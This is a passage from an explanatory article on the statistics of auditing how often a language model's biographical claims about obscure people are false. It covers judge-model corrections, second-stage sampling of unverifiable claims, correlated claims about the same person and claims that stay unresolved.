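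Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than human checks alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the judge to help at all. When both are 0.90, the judge helps only if the model's accuracy is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark.

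Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the checked sample and estimated how often people preferred the first model. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless. PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. But the 41 to 49 checked votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide at the same confidence level, so the judges, which were weak on this task, seem to have added nothing.

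These tests were about preferences, which a judge may predict better or worse than facts about obscure people. Even PPI++ can go wrong when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the gap at 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 points that excluded the true gap of 4.8.

Prediction-powered inference also depends heavily on the sample being random. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the model is more accurate on the checked claims than on the rest, even when the judge behaves identically on both. Suppose the auditor checked only claims about famous people, that the model was 90% accurate about them, and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 0.95 and 0.90 for everyone. The judge would accept 86.5% of the claims about famous people, which is 3.5 points too low. Adding 3.5 points to the 60% it accepts for obscure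 officials gives 63.5%, although the true figure is 59%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity gives the correct figure here, so it is the better choice when an auditor must use an old calibration sample and has good reason to think that the judge's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Checking the claims that stayed open

A judge that labels claims as supported, refuted or unverifiable separates out the claims whose truth is uncertain. For the 311 LLMpedia subjects outside Wikipedia that had web evidence, 0.6% of claims were refuted and 41.8% were unverifiable, so the false share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 42.4%. An auditor could narrow this range with a second-stage sample, drawn at random from the unverifiable claims and checked in depth.

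Suppose the auditor draws 200 of the unverifiable claims and finds that 50 are false. That is 25%, so the total is

0.6% + 0.25 × 41.8% = 11%

The margin of error for the 25% is 6 points. Since the 25% applies to only 41.8% of the claims, the margin for the total is 0.418 × 6, or 2.5 points. The range for the total has narrowed from almost 42 points to 5, and now runs from about 8.5% to 13.5%.

Spreading the same 200 checks over all the claims would give a margin of about 4.3 points, because more than half of them would go to claims the judge had already marked supported. But the second-stage estimate is more precise only because it takes the judge's "supported" and "refuted" verdicts as correct. If 3% of the supported claims are false, perhaps because the evidence was about a namesake, the share of all claims that are false rises from 11% to almost 13%. An auditor should therefore set aside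 some of the checks for supported claims.

The result also leaves out the 122 subjects for which the search found no usable evidence. These subjects need their own sample, because claims about them may be false far more often than claims that are merely missing from a short web page.

Each further gain in precision requires more checks than the last. Reducing the margin from 2.5 points to 1 would take about 1,260 checks instead of 200.

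### Several claims about the same person

These margins of error assume that whether one claim is true is independent of whether the others are. Claims about the same person aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can make many of them false. If a model confuses the deputy mayor with the surveyor two counties away, it will probably get her birth year, birthplace and former job wrong together. In Monperrus's test, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the wrong year, university and subject for his doctorate.

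The judge's mistakes also come in groups. A search that returns the surveyor's website can produce a wrong verdict on every claim in the biography.

The effect on precision depends on how strongly the claims about one person are correlated. As with a panel of judges that share errors, the equivalent number of independent claims is the number of claims ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is now the number of claims per person and ρ is the correlation between claims about the same person. The table shows the result for the second-stage sample of 200 claims, with an illustrative correlation of 0.3.

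| People | Claims per person | Equivalent independent claims | Margin of error for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±2.5 points |
| 50 | 4 | 105 | ±3.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 54 | ±4.8 |

An auditor who checked ten claims about each of 20 people and ignored the correlation between claims about the same person would report a margin of error about half as large as it should be. Checking one claim about each of 200 people would be best if every claim took the same effort to check. But once the auditor has the deputy mayor on the telephone, asking three more questions takes little extra effort, so 50 calls with four questions each may be a better use of a small budget.

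The correlation between one model's claims about a rare entity is unknown, but it could be large. In Li and Shi's data, the entity explained 56% of the variation in whether a response earned credit, while the model explained 9%. These figures come from comparing different models' answers about the same entity, so they don't measure the correlation between one model's claims. They do suggest that whether an answer contains anything true depends mostly on whom the question is about.

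The published corrections don't account for the relationship between claims about the same person. Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues assume independent observations, and Fiedler leaves related test items out of scope. Fiedler's method for calculating intervals can still be adapted. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the data and records how much the estimate varies. An auditor would draw people instead of individual claims, and keep all the claims about each person together. This still needs a reasonable number of people, because with only 20, one badly confused biography can noticeably change the result.

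Saeed and Razniewski warn that even a perfect score for an individual LLMpedia article covers only the ten or so claims they sampled from it. Ten true claims about the deputy mayor are good evidence that the model is describing the right person, but the article could still mention a prize that the model invented.

### Claims that the auditor still can't settle

Some claims will remain unresolved even after a telephone call and a day in the archive. Suppose the auditor can settle only 120 of the 200 sampled claims, and 30 of those 120 are false. Dropping the other 80 gives 25% again, and a total of 11%, but this assumes that the 80 are false as often as the 120.

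The open claims may well be false more often than the settled ones, because an invented detail such as a gardening prize is hard to disprove, even by telephone. If 60% of the 80 open claims are false, 78 of the 200 are false, or 39%, and the total is 17%, which is outside the reported interval of about 8 to 14%.

A model may be more accurate about the people who reply to an auditor than about those who don't. A serving councillor with an official email address is easy to reach, and the web page that lists the address may also have given the model training data on the councillor's career. Officials who have died or moved away can't correct anything, and the model may make more errors about them. If an auditor writes to 500 officials and 150 reply, the error rate for those 150 could be well below the rate for the other 350.

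If we assume nothing about the 80 open claims, between 30 and 110 of the 200 are false, which puts the total share of false claims between 7% and 24%. This range is much narrower than the original 0.6% to 42.4%, though it doesn't yet allow for chance differences between samples.

The auditor can narrow it further by taking a random 20 of the 80 and trying much harder to check them, for example by visiting a second archive or finding relatives and former colleagues. If 12 of the 20 are false, the estimate for the 80 is 60% false, and the overall estimate is 17%, give or take about 4 points. The 20 have to be chosen at random, because picking the ones that look easiest would bring back the bias that the extra effort was meant to remove. The auditor also has to settle nearly all of them.

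Saeed and Razniewski note that a claim nobody can verify today may become verifiable or refutable as sources change. An auditor who keeps a list of unresolved claims can recheck them when the county digitises its archive. But newly published pages may contain a chatbot's guesses, so the auditor would need to check the claims against the scanned documents rather than new search results.
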